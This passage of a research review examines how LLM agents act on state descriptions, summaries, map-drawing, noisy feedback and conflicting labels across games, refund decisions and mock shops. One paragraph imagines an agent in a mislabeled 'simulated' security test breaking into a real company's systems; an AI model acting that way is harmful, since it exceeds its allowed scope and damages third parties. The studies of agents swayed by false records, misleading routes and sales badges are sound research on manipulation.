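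| Llama3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25* | 0.20 | 0.35* |
| Phi4-14B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70* | 0.53 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98* | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Seven of the eight models did better on Tower of Hanoi when the summary replaced the history. The best next move depends only on where the disks are now, so an ideal player can ignore the history, but these models evidently couldn't.

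In Messenger, four models improved and four got worse. Some summaries left out important details. Llama3.1-8B, for example, wrote that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby, but not how far away each was. Some models also stood still when the message was one step away, which looks like a failure of reasoning that a better summary might not fix.

Only the four models that accept images played BabyAI. Summaries helped in some tasks, but on Open, which requires opening a door, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.40 with summaries. The other three models scored zero with or without them. A BabyAI agent sees only part of its surroundings, so its history can contain facts that are missing from the current view. Wong and colleagues also found false claims in some summaries that the agent had picked something up, and the agent then stopped too early.

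On Open, successes fell from eight in ten runs to four in ten with the summary. If the summary made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The drop is a warning that summaries can do harm, but it is weak evidence of how much.

The summaries also required an extra call to the model at each step, in which the model read the full history. The agent's prompt was shorter, but the whole system used more tokens. The extra call gave the model another chance to work out what was going on, so the gains on Tower of Hanoi could come partly from more processing.

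### What happens with a perfect summary

An agent can fail with a summary because the summary is bad or because the agent can't use a good one. To separate these two causes, Wong and colleagues had a program write the summary for Tower of Hanoi, stating the goal and the true positions of the disks. They ran three models five times with each description.

| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Perfect summary |
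|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The first two models scored higher with a perfect summary than with their own, and the difference shows roughly how much errors in their summaries had lowered their scores. Both still scored well below 1 with the perfect summary, so those errors explain only part of their difficulty. LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B failed completely even with the perfect summary, so the quality of the summary wasn't the problem.

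Repetition may explain that zero. If a model tries an illegal move, the disks stay where they are, so the perfect summary stays the same. A model that gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt will try the move again. A full history shows that the move has already failed. If this is what happened, a summary can contain everything an ideal player needs and still leave out something a weak player needs.

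The scores also vary a lot between experiments. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.70 with its own summary in the first experiment and 0.49 in this one. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.98 on Tower of Hanoi with a summary in the first experiment and 0.65 in a later one. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, measured separately how much an agent loses because a summary is too short and how much it loses because the summary contains the wrong facts. Let *L* be the agent's loss at a decision, which is higher when it gives the correct action a lower probability. They split the total loss from using a summary into two parts:

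*L*(summary) − *L*(history) = [*L*(best) − *L*(history)] + [*L*(summary) − *L*(best)]

Here "best" means the most useful of eight summaries that the model wrote with access to the whole history. The first bracket is the loss from the length limit, and the second is the loss from having to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter.

One experiment used text-based cooking games, where the agent has to find ingredients and tools and follow a recipe, and one wrong cut loses the game. The agent was a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained beforehand to act on both full histories and short summaries. It won 44 of 45 games with the full history, and between 44 and 45 with a perfect summary of about 47 tokens. When a language model wrote summaries of up to 128 tokens, the agent won at most five of 45 games. Nearly all the loss came from poor choices about what to keep in the summaries.

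These results suggest that shortening a description doesn't help by itself. An agent trained on full histories won almost every game with them, so even a perfect summary could improve on that only slightly. The model-written summaries were also short, but they led to very poor results.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* provides similar evidence from an agent that had no such training. In one run on the Heat & Place tasks, the agent succeeded 85% of the time with the learned record, which averaged 172 tokens of input, and 25% of the time with summaries from ACON, which averaged 201 tokens.

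Model-written summaries are especially risky over many steps, because each rewrite can drop a fact. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the chance that the fact remains is about 60% after ten rewrites and 13% after forty. Shen and Li found that losses grew as the agent had to carry facts for longer. Their best prompt listed the kinds of facts to keep and allowed 256 tokens. With it, the agent won 40% of games with no added delay and 22% when it first had to wander for forty steps.

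### The same facts in different formats

Tower of Hanoi also allows a clean test of organisation, because a designer can write the same position in several ways without losing any facts. Wong and colleagues compared four formats: plain sentences, a list with some words attached, a dictionary and a matrix. The dictionary, a format from programming, pairs each peg with its disks, as in {"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []}. The matrix is a grid of numbers with −1 in every empty space.

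| Model | Sentences | Tagged list | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Organisation alone can matter, since Llama3.3-70B scored 0.67 when the state was described in sentences and 0.22 when it was given as a matrix. Some models read −1 in the matrix as a disk, and LLaVA-7B kept trying to take disks from empty pegs.

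Wong and colleagues suggest that dictionaries suit models with more training on code, but their evidence is thin. Of their two examples, DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.33 to 0.45, which they don't mark as significant, and Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 0.33 with both formats. They also mark Llama3.1-8B's scores with sentences and with the tagged list as significantly different, although both are 0.13, so their significance markers should be read with some caution.

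In Messenger, sentences again did well across models. Replacing them with a grid of symbols cut DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.58 to 0.39, and agents often lost track of which symbol was the enemy and which was the goal. Adding the agent's own coordinates to the sentences raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score to 0.75 but lowered LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B's from 0.43 to 0.23, apparently by distracting it.

### Doing the arithmetic for the model

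Some formats require the model to do a calculation. In *PARL*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) gave GPT-4o either a game's own state codes or sentences that a short script had decoded from them. The model played three games for 100 rounds each, and its prompt included the states, actions and rewards from all earlier rounds.

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes. The code for its position is 4 × row + column, counting from zero, so 6 means row 1, column 2. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, and a single number covers everything:

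code = ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

A model has to do three divisions to read the code 328. Dividing 328 by 4 gives 82 and a remainder of 0, which is the destination. Dividing 82 by 5 gives 16 and a remainder of 2, which is the passenger's location. Dividing 16 by 5 gives row 3 and column 1. The code contains all the information in the decoded sentence, but the model has to do this arithmetic before choosing a move.

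With decoded sentences, GPT-4o's average reward in Frozen Lake reached the maximum of 1 after 32 rounds, compared with only 0.55 by the end with raw codes. In Taxi, the model chose roughly at random when given raw codes. Sentences helped it learn to avoid some penalties, but it never completed a trip.

The third game, Blackjack, is weaker evidence. The average reward reached 0.6 with sentences and 0.3 with the raw list of cards, but each average covers only five rounds, and no strategy earns that much in the long run. Over 100 test rounds, GPT-4o averaged 0.20 with sentences, and agents trained by standard reinforcement learning averaged about zero.

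Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, tested a still simpler calculation. They gave models either a list of random outcomes or a count of each outcome, and asked for the most common one. The list had five entries for every possible outcome and ranged from 60 to 270 entries. Llama3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini were right at least 96% of the time at every size when given counts, but their accuracy with the list fell steeply as it grew.

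Accuracy also fell when the number of possible outcomes stayed at 12 and only the list got longer. Pournemat and colleagues then let GPT-4.1-mini write and run a program to count the entries. Its accuracy rose almost to the level it had reached when given the counts, although the long list was still in the prompt. This suggests that the model had difficulty counting but could handle the long list when a program counted for it.

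### Why the studies disagree about the best format

Wong and colleagues favor sentences, but Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, favor a grid of text symbols. They had Llama3-70b read descriptions of BabyAI states and suggest moves to a separate agent that was learning by trial and error. They tried four formats for the descriptions: sentences, a symbol grid with a legend, structured lists, and directions relative to the agent, such as "ahead" and "to your left". They found the grid the most consistent and reliable, but report no scores for the other three formats.

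Even with the grid, the model often made mistakes. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of its suggestions by hand and found that it had read the state correctly in 76% of them. About 73% of the suggestions matched the best move.

The results disagree partly because the sentences in these studies left different amounts of calculation to the model. Jain and Grossmann's sentences gave positions as coordinates, such as a red key at (3,2), so the model had to compare pairs of numbers to find a direction. The sentences in Messenger gave distances directly, and those in *PARL* gave the result of the division or addition. Sentences may therefore be harder to use than a grid when the model has to compare coordinates, but easier when they give the distance.

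The tasks also require different information. A grid makes it easy to see which way to walk, but it hides the synonyms that an agent needs in Messenger to tell an enemy from a goal. In Tower of Hanoi, a good format shows which disk is on top of each peg. Models differ too, and small experiments add noise, so no format is likely to be best everywhere. It is more useful to ask how much a model must work out from a format before it can choose an action, and whether it can do so reliably.

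### Why it can help to draw the map

Wong and colleagues' third experiment suggests that preparing the information for an agent in advance isn't always best. They started with a text summary and added either an image of the current state or an instruction to draw a map in text before acting, a method called Visualization-of-Thought. By their count, drawing a map improved the score in 15 of 24 comparisons, and adding an image improved it in 10.

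Qwen3-VL-32B gained most from drawing maps. Its score rose from 0.40 to 1.00 on Open and from 0.10 to 1.00 on PickUp, where the agent must find and pick up an object. Smaller models often drew incorrect maps, and LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B's score fell from 0.52 to 0.12 on GoTo, the simplest task.

Qwen2.5VL-7B did better with a map it drew itself than with a perfect one, which suggests that its own map did not help by supplying information. Wong and colleagues had a program draw the perfect map from the true state and gave it to three models in 25 runs of PickUp. Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 0.24 with no map, 0.68 with its own map and 0.16 with the perfect map. The other two models did badly in all three cases.

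Wong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from constructing the map. To place each object, the model has to work out the object's position relative to the others, one step at a time, and it writes the results down before choosing an action. A model given a finished map doesn't have to do this.

They also suggest a rival explanation, that the program's layout and symbols may have been unfamiliar, whereas a model that draws its own map can use conventions it knows from training. To test this, a researcher could take a map that the model drew and paste it into a fresh prompt for the same moment. If the pasted map helped as much as drawing one, familiar symbols would explain the benefit, and if it helped less, the act of drawing would. In a third condition, the model could write the same amount of reasoning without drawing anything, to show whether the map matters at all.

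### A puzzle where accurate reports led to repetition

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a case where errors in the description seemed to help the agent. In most of the other experiments in this section, the assumption is that the description is accurate or that errors do harm. Their agent had to solve the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and the agent has to discover how the other parts determine whether it can move. The agent wins by moving one particular part within 20 steps.

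Zenkri and Brock tested the language model o1 on a puzzle in which it chose which part to move and a robot arm carried out each choice. They gave the model color images, color images with depth, or a perfect list of every part's position, and ran ten trials with each. The model solved the puzzle in eight of the ten trials with each type of input.

The difference was in speed. Eight trials had succeeded by step 11 with color images and by step 15 with the perfect list. This comparison depends on one trial in each group, the eighth-fastest, although the images were also ahead at most earlier points. With so few trials, the evidence is weak at best.

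The model misjudged the result of a move 4.9% of the time with the perfect list, 21.7% with color images and 26.8% when depth was added to the images. Zenkri and Brock wondered whether these mistakes were helping. Images and lists also differ in format and in what they show, so the two researchers used a simulation in which they could change accuracy alone.

In the simulation, GPT-4o received a list of positions, but the harness sometimes reported the opposite of what GPT-4o's last action had done. Zenkri and Brock tested seven error rates from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials at each. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when every report was true. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of reports were false, and fell at higher error rates.

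At that error rate, a report is almost useless as evidence. If a part is equally likely to have moved or not, a report gives only about 0.03 bits of information about whether it moved, compared with 1 bit for an accurate report. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal agent could not gain from the change, so GPT-4o must have gained because it used accurate reports poorly.

GPT-4o's weakness seems to be repetition. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. GPT-4o's tendency to loop was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false than when none were, and it succeeded less often where it looped more. When a part fails to move, an accurate report shows the same positions as before, which does little to steer the model toward a different action. A false report changes the prompt and may break the loop.

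The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the noise could have helped in other ways. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a related problem in small models, which often repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. When the transcript showed the failure of a different call, most of the effect disappeared. The models seem to copy an action largely because its text is in the prompt, even when the next line shows that it failed.

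The Lockbox results are not evidence against fidelity in general. A hand-written strategy based on how people solve such puzzles received the same perfect list as o1 and succeeded every time, so the list contained enough information for a better agent to solve the puzzle. Zenkri and Brock warn against treating the gain from noise as better reasoning. They also note that they tested only OpenAI models that are no longer among the best.

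In other tasks, more accurate and detailed feedback helps. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) compared chip-design agents that received no results from their actions, only a pass or fail, or full results. Full results improved accuracy by 7.7 percentage points over no results and by 4.6 points over pass or fail. Pass or fail also cost more than full results, because the agents had to guess what was wrong. An error message from a design tool can suggest what to change, whereas a stuck part in the Lockbox only rules out one option.

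### An experiment to separate the explanations

The cooking games would suit a direct test because a program can identify the facts each decision needs. A researcher could take moments from many games and give a frozen model four versions of each moment. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| The prompt contains | If removing text helps | If organisation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Low score | Low score |
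| Only the relevant lines of the history, unedited | High score | Low score |
| Full history and a perfect summary | Low score | High score |
| Perfect summary alone | High score | High score |

The second version only removes text, and the third only reorganises the facts. If both explanations are partly right, these versions should score between the other two. A fifth version could replace the irrelevant lines with the same amount of neutral text, to test whether old observations lower scores because of their length or their content.

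Repetition needs a separate test in the Lockbox simulation. The harness could add an accurate list of the moves the agent has already tried from the current position and what happened each time. The researcher would run the puzzle with and without this list, in each case with no false reports and with 40% false reports. If false reports help only by breaking loops, the list should remove most of their advantage. If they still helped just as much, something else would have to explain the advantage.

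Both tests would need far more runs than most of these studies used. A researcher needs about 135 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 65% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

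## What agents do when a label and the evidence disagree

Suppose the harness in the shooting game printed "LOW (80%)". The percentage shows that the label is wrong. An agent that checks labels against the details would keep fighting, so the bad label would do no harm, but one that defers to labels would retreat. Whoever writes the labels would in effect decide when that agent retreats.

Nobody appears to have run that test, but researchers have given agents labels that conflicted with the details in refund claims, navigation puzzles and online shops. Agents often followed the label, sometimes even when the details were enough to determine the right answer. In one study, though, they ignored an accurate label.

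### Recorded decisions in refund claims

A company that uses a language model to decide claims may show it similar past cases alongside the policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the facts of those cases or the decisions recorded for them influence the model. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, and chose 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. Each prompt included three past cases, all near-copies of the request with a few facts changed.

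In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved it in three of six tries. Yao and colleagues then added three weaker claims as past cases, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the request when all three claims were labeled DENY, and approved it every time when the same claims were labeled APPROVE.

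The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. Without past cases, it was 51.5%.

| Past cases in the prompt | Recorded as DENY | No recorded decision | Recorded as APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Deserve denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing only the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 percentage points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. But past cases with strong facts made approval less likely. A complaint about ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to one about a stay with no running water.

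These effects nearly cancel when the records are correct. Strong claims marked APPROVE led to 40.0% approval, and weak claims marked DENY led to 32.1%. A company that tested its system only with accurate records might conclude that past cases hardly matter, and miss how much incorrect records could change its decisions.

Some of this influence may be good reasoning, since it is fair to approve a stronger claim if a weaker one was approved. DeepSeek also did not follow all records equally. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approvals by only 6.3 points, which could be chance. But the prompt told DeepSeek to apply the written criteria, and under those criteria the approvals of the weak claims were mistakes.

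Warnings reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a separate run, the recorded decisions moved approvals by 39.0 points without a warning. The effect fell to 21.8 points with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria, and to 29.1 points with an instruction not to rely on past decisions.

Yao and colleagues also tested six other models. They added a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only on the rule that made the request a close call. The table shows the rise in approval rate, in percentage points, when the recorded decision changed from DENY to APPROVE, and when strong cases without a recorded decision replaced weak ones. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

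| Model | Record, original cases | Record, same-rule cases | Facts, original cases | Facts, same-rule cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1* | +51.9* | −23.8* | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2* | +31.3* | −22.1* | −13.3* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0* | +23.1* | −27.2* | −31.3* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0* | −40.5* |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3* | +36.4* | −19.5* | −30.3* |
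| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8* | −25.1* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9* | −27.2* | −41.0* |

Four of the seven models moved towards the recorded decisions. An average near zero can result from changes in both directions. For example, with the same-rule cases, APPROVE records raised Opus's approvals on 11 requests and lowered them on 20. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but other models may have found them easier. Sol agreed with a panel of human annotators 94.9% of the time when it saw no past cases.

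### A misleading route on a complete map

Satla and Nagaraj, who measured preferences for arbitrary labels, also tested how models respond to misleading directions. On each of 96 maps, a model moved among 16 to 33 connected locations, looking for a target worth 1 point while a decoy elsewhere was worth 0.7. At every step, the prompt could include a suggested route from an outside source, with no indication of its quality. Helpful routes led to the target and misleading ones to the decoy. Some prompts described only what the model had seen so far, while others listed every connection and reward.

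The table shows how many of 192 attempts reached the target.

| What the model had | Command A | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local view, no advice | 38 | 31 | 25 |
| Local view, helpful route | 179 | 192 | 190 |
| Local view, misleading route | 22 | 38 | 8 |
| Full map, no advice | 136 | 153 | 9 |
| Full map, misleading route | 100 | 127 | 11 |

The full map gave a model enough information to tell that the suggested route ended at the smaller reward, but misleading advice still cut Command A's success rate by 18.8 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.5. Wasted moves alone can't explain these drops, because a model could follow the whole wrong route and still reach the target with at least two moves to spare. Gemini's results with the full map are weak evidence of how advice affects it, since its replies hit the length limit in about 95% of those attempts.

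The harm came from maps where the misleading route went wrong at the first step. On those 48 maps, bad advice lowered success by 44.8 points for Command A and 34.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. On the other 48, where the good and bad routes began the same way, bad advice raised success by 7.3 points for both models. The two groups contain different maps, so some other difference between them could explain the result. But the pattern is what one would expect if the models took the first steps of the advice without checking where it ended.

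### Badges, defaults and position in online shops

Shopping agents meet labels that somebody has a financial interest in writing. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the positions and badges, and varied the prices and ratings. In their statistical model, a badge of strength β changes a product's chance of selection from *p* to

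*p* e^β / (1 − *p* + *p* e^β)

The "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 (β = 1.06), 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The agents therefore treated the shop's endorsement as a recommendation and a paid placement as a mild warning, as a careful human shopper might.

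The models' response to position is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, where the product had a 4.5% chance of being chosen. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced such effects, and the effects remained when the models received a ranked list of data instead of a picture of the page.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much contrary evidence a badge can outweigh by expressing its influence as a price. They offered an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest percentage increase, *g*, at which that product's share of choices, *S*(*g*), is at most ½. The table gives results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

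| Added sentence | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the low-stock product 95% of the time, but a 1.6% price increase cancelled this preference. It also gave more weight to relevant endorsements. A recommendation from audio experts offset a price increase of only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts offset 21.6%.

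These results look like selective trust, although the last row of the table doesn't fit that explanation well. Its two sentences report the same return rate, yet switching from one to the other influenced choices more than a price difference of more than 20% did. The switch had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B.

A high price-equivalent can also mean that an agent overlooks prices. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time and Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. Nova Micro also kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but because it barely reacted to prices in general, this is weak evidence of how much it relies on best-seller claims.

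A label affects an agent's choice more when there is less other evidence. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a shopping site, and added a persuasive sentence to one product in each pair. For GPT-5, the sentence raised the chance that the product was chosen by 13.4 percentage points when prices and ratings could differ, 21.7 when ratings were equal, and 53.3 when both were equal. For people, the increase was 9.9 points when prices and ratings could differ. A few of the sentences, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", changed the offer itself, so it isn't a mistake to be influenced by them.

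Agents can also disregard an endorsement when they have a reason to. In six models that Cherep and colleagues tested further, expert endorsements had almost no effect when the prompt said the user didn't trust experts. When it said the user valued them highly, the models almost always followed the endorsement.

A default gives an agent less reason to choose a product than a label about its quality does. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a mock grocery store, where they picked one of two products in each of six categories. With no influence, they would choose a given product half the time on average. When the store had preselected it, agents kept it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high reasoning setting. When a label said it had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose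 it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with the high setting.

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of removing it. A more favorable reading is that customer satisfaction is relevant to the choice and a preselected box mostly isn't, so an agent that reasons more should give more weight to the first and less to the second. The store also gave agents little else to go on, only a picture and a brief description of each product. The user had stated no preference, so accepting the default may have had no downside.

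### A mistaken statement about a simulation

A wrong label could do much more damage outside a mock shop. Suppose a company tells an agent that a security test takes place in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent finds signs that the systems are real, such as recent messages from customers. If it acts on the label despite these signs, it may break into another company's computers.

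Here "simulation" effectively labels the entire environment, and believing that label removes the usual reasons for caution. An agent that checks labels against the evidence would stop and ask whether the systems were real.

### An accurate record that agents ignored

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that agents could go off track even when the prompt accurately recorded their progress, so they were not simply deferring to it. The agents worked through a project over 44 turns while the user requested steps out of order, canceled one and sometimes mentioned finished work. To succeed, an agent had to do every requested step once if it was eligible, repeat a step only on request, and do nothing that was blocked or canceled.

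The researchers varied how the record of finished, blocked and canceled steps reached the agent. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-235B without reasoning.

| What the agent had | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 50% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 59% |
| Its own unverified record | 70% | 79% |
| An instruction each turn, based on the record | 84% | 87% |
| The instruction, and a program that refused wrong actions | 98% | 98% |

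In one run, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent noted in its reply that the checklist marked this step as done, then obtained the certificate again. The label was correct, but the agent treated the new mention as a new instruction.

The agent did better with a record it wrote itself, although nobody checked that record for errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a state down may commit an agent to it more strongly than reading it does. Writing also makes the model work out the current state each turn, which may be why drawing a map helped agents in BabyAI. The finding about self-written records comes from one model without reasoning, and it reversed on PM-Bench, a test where the hard part is recognizing when something is due.

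Models deferred to the label too much in the approval study and too little in this one. This may be because APPROVE is one of the answers the model could give, whereas DONE describes a situation, from which the model must infer that it should do nothing. The instructions in the project study removed the need for that inference by telling the agent what to do, and they worked much better than the checklist. If this explanation is right, an agent would follow the label "RETREAT" more readily than "LOW", whatever the health figure beside it.

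Stronger control over the agent helps only if the record is correct. When Zhang and colleagues introduced about two errors per project into the record, the agent's success rate with the program that refused wrong actions fell from 98% to 41%. When they reworded the user's requests, the software matched a few of them to the wrong step. The agent followed the resulting mistaken instructions, and its success rate with instructions fell from 92% to 58%, while its success rate with the checklist barely changed.

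### Information inside the model that doesn't guide its choice

An agent might also take in the evidence but fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* looks for this inside three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one of two tasks, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid and saw only the neighboring squares, though the prompt kept a record of those it had seen earlier. In the other, it shopped on a simulated website.

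The researchers trained a probe, a linear formula that estimates how good each action is from a model's internal activations. In the grid, the correct values came from the shortest route to the goal on the part of the map the agent had seen. The probe identified the best action while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of grid states and 40% to 44% of shopping states. The reverse happened in less than 2% of grid states and 8% to 13% of shopping states. The paper calls this gap value-policy dissociation.

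A successful probe doesn't prove that the model had worked out the best action. The probe learned from correct answers, so it may combine facts in the activations that the model never combines. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe found did little to change the models' choices.

The researchers got better results by measuring how activations naturally change when one action becomes better than another, then adding that change while the model was deciding. On 100 test grids, success rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for another and from 59% to 68% for the largest. Some of the gain may have come from replacing moves into known obstacles with the probe's preferred move, which the researchers also did. Still, the results make it plausible that some agents can read information but fail to use it, in which case a clearer description might not help them.

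### When deferring is sensible

The main defense of deference is that most labels are right. Suppose an agent faces a choice with two options. Its own reading of the evidence is right with probability *q* and the label is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the probability that the label is right is

*r*(1 − *q*) / [*r*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)]

With *r* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.80, the label has an 83% chance of being correct, so the agent should follow it. If the details are nearly conclusive, with *q* = 0.999, that chance falls to 2%. Deferring to the label can therefore make sense for a borderline refund claim, but almost never for "LOW (80%)".

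In the approval study, DeepSeek agreed with the human annotators 20.5 percentage points more often when the recorded decisions matched the annotators' answer than when it saw no past cases, and 18.6 points less often when the records contradicted that answer. As a rough estimate, if the records match with probability *p*, the expected change in agreement is 20.5*p* − 18.6(1 − *p*) points, which is positive whenever *p* is above about 48%. For a company whose records are right nine times in ten, DeepSeek's deference to them would raise agreement by about 17 points.

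Agents with a full map have less reason to follow directions. Even if a helpful route had brought Command A to the target every time, the model would have gained only 29 points over working alone, while it lost 19 with a misleading route. Directions would have to be right about 39% of the time to be worth having, or 40% for GPT-4.1-mini.

An agent that relies on these averages is assuming that mistakes are random and about equally harmful. But a seller has a reason to write "best-selling" even when the product is a poor choice. In the imagined security test, one wrong statement could lead to a break-in, so the agent should stop and check if there is even a small chance that the systems are real. The warehouse robot faced the same problem when BLOCKED usually meant a box but occasionally a person.

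### Telling trust from inattention

An agent that trusts a label and one that overlooks the details can make the same choice, but they should react differently when told how reliable the label is. A researcher could take moments from the shooting game where the health figure and the label conflict, and tell the agent that past labels were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, with examples that match the stated rate. With two options, a label that is right half the time gives no information, so a trusting agent should ignore it, and at 5% the agent should favor the option the label doesn't support. An inattentive agent would follow the label in all three cases.

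The warnings in the approval study come close to this, but the results are inconclusive. A warning that some records may be wrong still allows that most are right, so a model that trusts the warning should follow the records less but not ignore them. DeepSeek did that, but a model that took the warning into account only some of the time would show the same pattern.

It would also help to have the agent write down the health figure before it acts. If it then stops following the wrong label, it had probably been overlooking the number. If it writes "80%" and still retreats, regardless of how often the label has been right before, it has read the evidence but not used it.

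A further test could vary the penalty for checking. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) used a game in which an agent can accept a default basket of prizes, or decline it and lose two points for each hidden value it reveals. The default basket has the most prizes, though prizes differ in value, so accepting it can be a good decision when the penalty is high. If there were no penalty, an agent that had accepted the default to save points would start checking, while an inattentive agent would still accept it.

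## Whether stronger models outgrow the sensitivity

Many of the experiments described so far used models that were well out of date by late 2026. The traffic game used GPT-4o, the Lockbox used o1 and GPT-4o, and the comparison of Tower of Hanoi formats used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. If these models reacted to wording and format because they read poorly, better models should stop doing so, but the reactions should persist if they are inherent in acting on a description.

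Recent papers don't necessarily test recent models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported that replacing meaningful names with nonsense cut success on a planning puzzle from 67.5% to 40%. They present this as a finding about language models in general, but they tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on 40 puzzles. The refund study is an exception because it included newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

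### The same puzzle with the words changed

The puzzle is a version of Mystery Blocksworld, which researchers have used for years to test how models perform when only the words change. In ordinary Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. The mystery version keeps the rules but renames the actions and relations, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it. The prompt states every rule, so an ideal reader would do equally well on both versions.

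*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but every ordinary model solved less than 5% of the renamed ones. When the prompt explained how to translate the words back, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems, compared with about 35% of the plain ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings, though that version also used a different prompt format.

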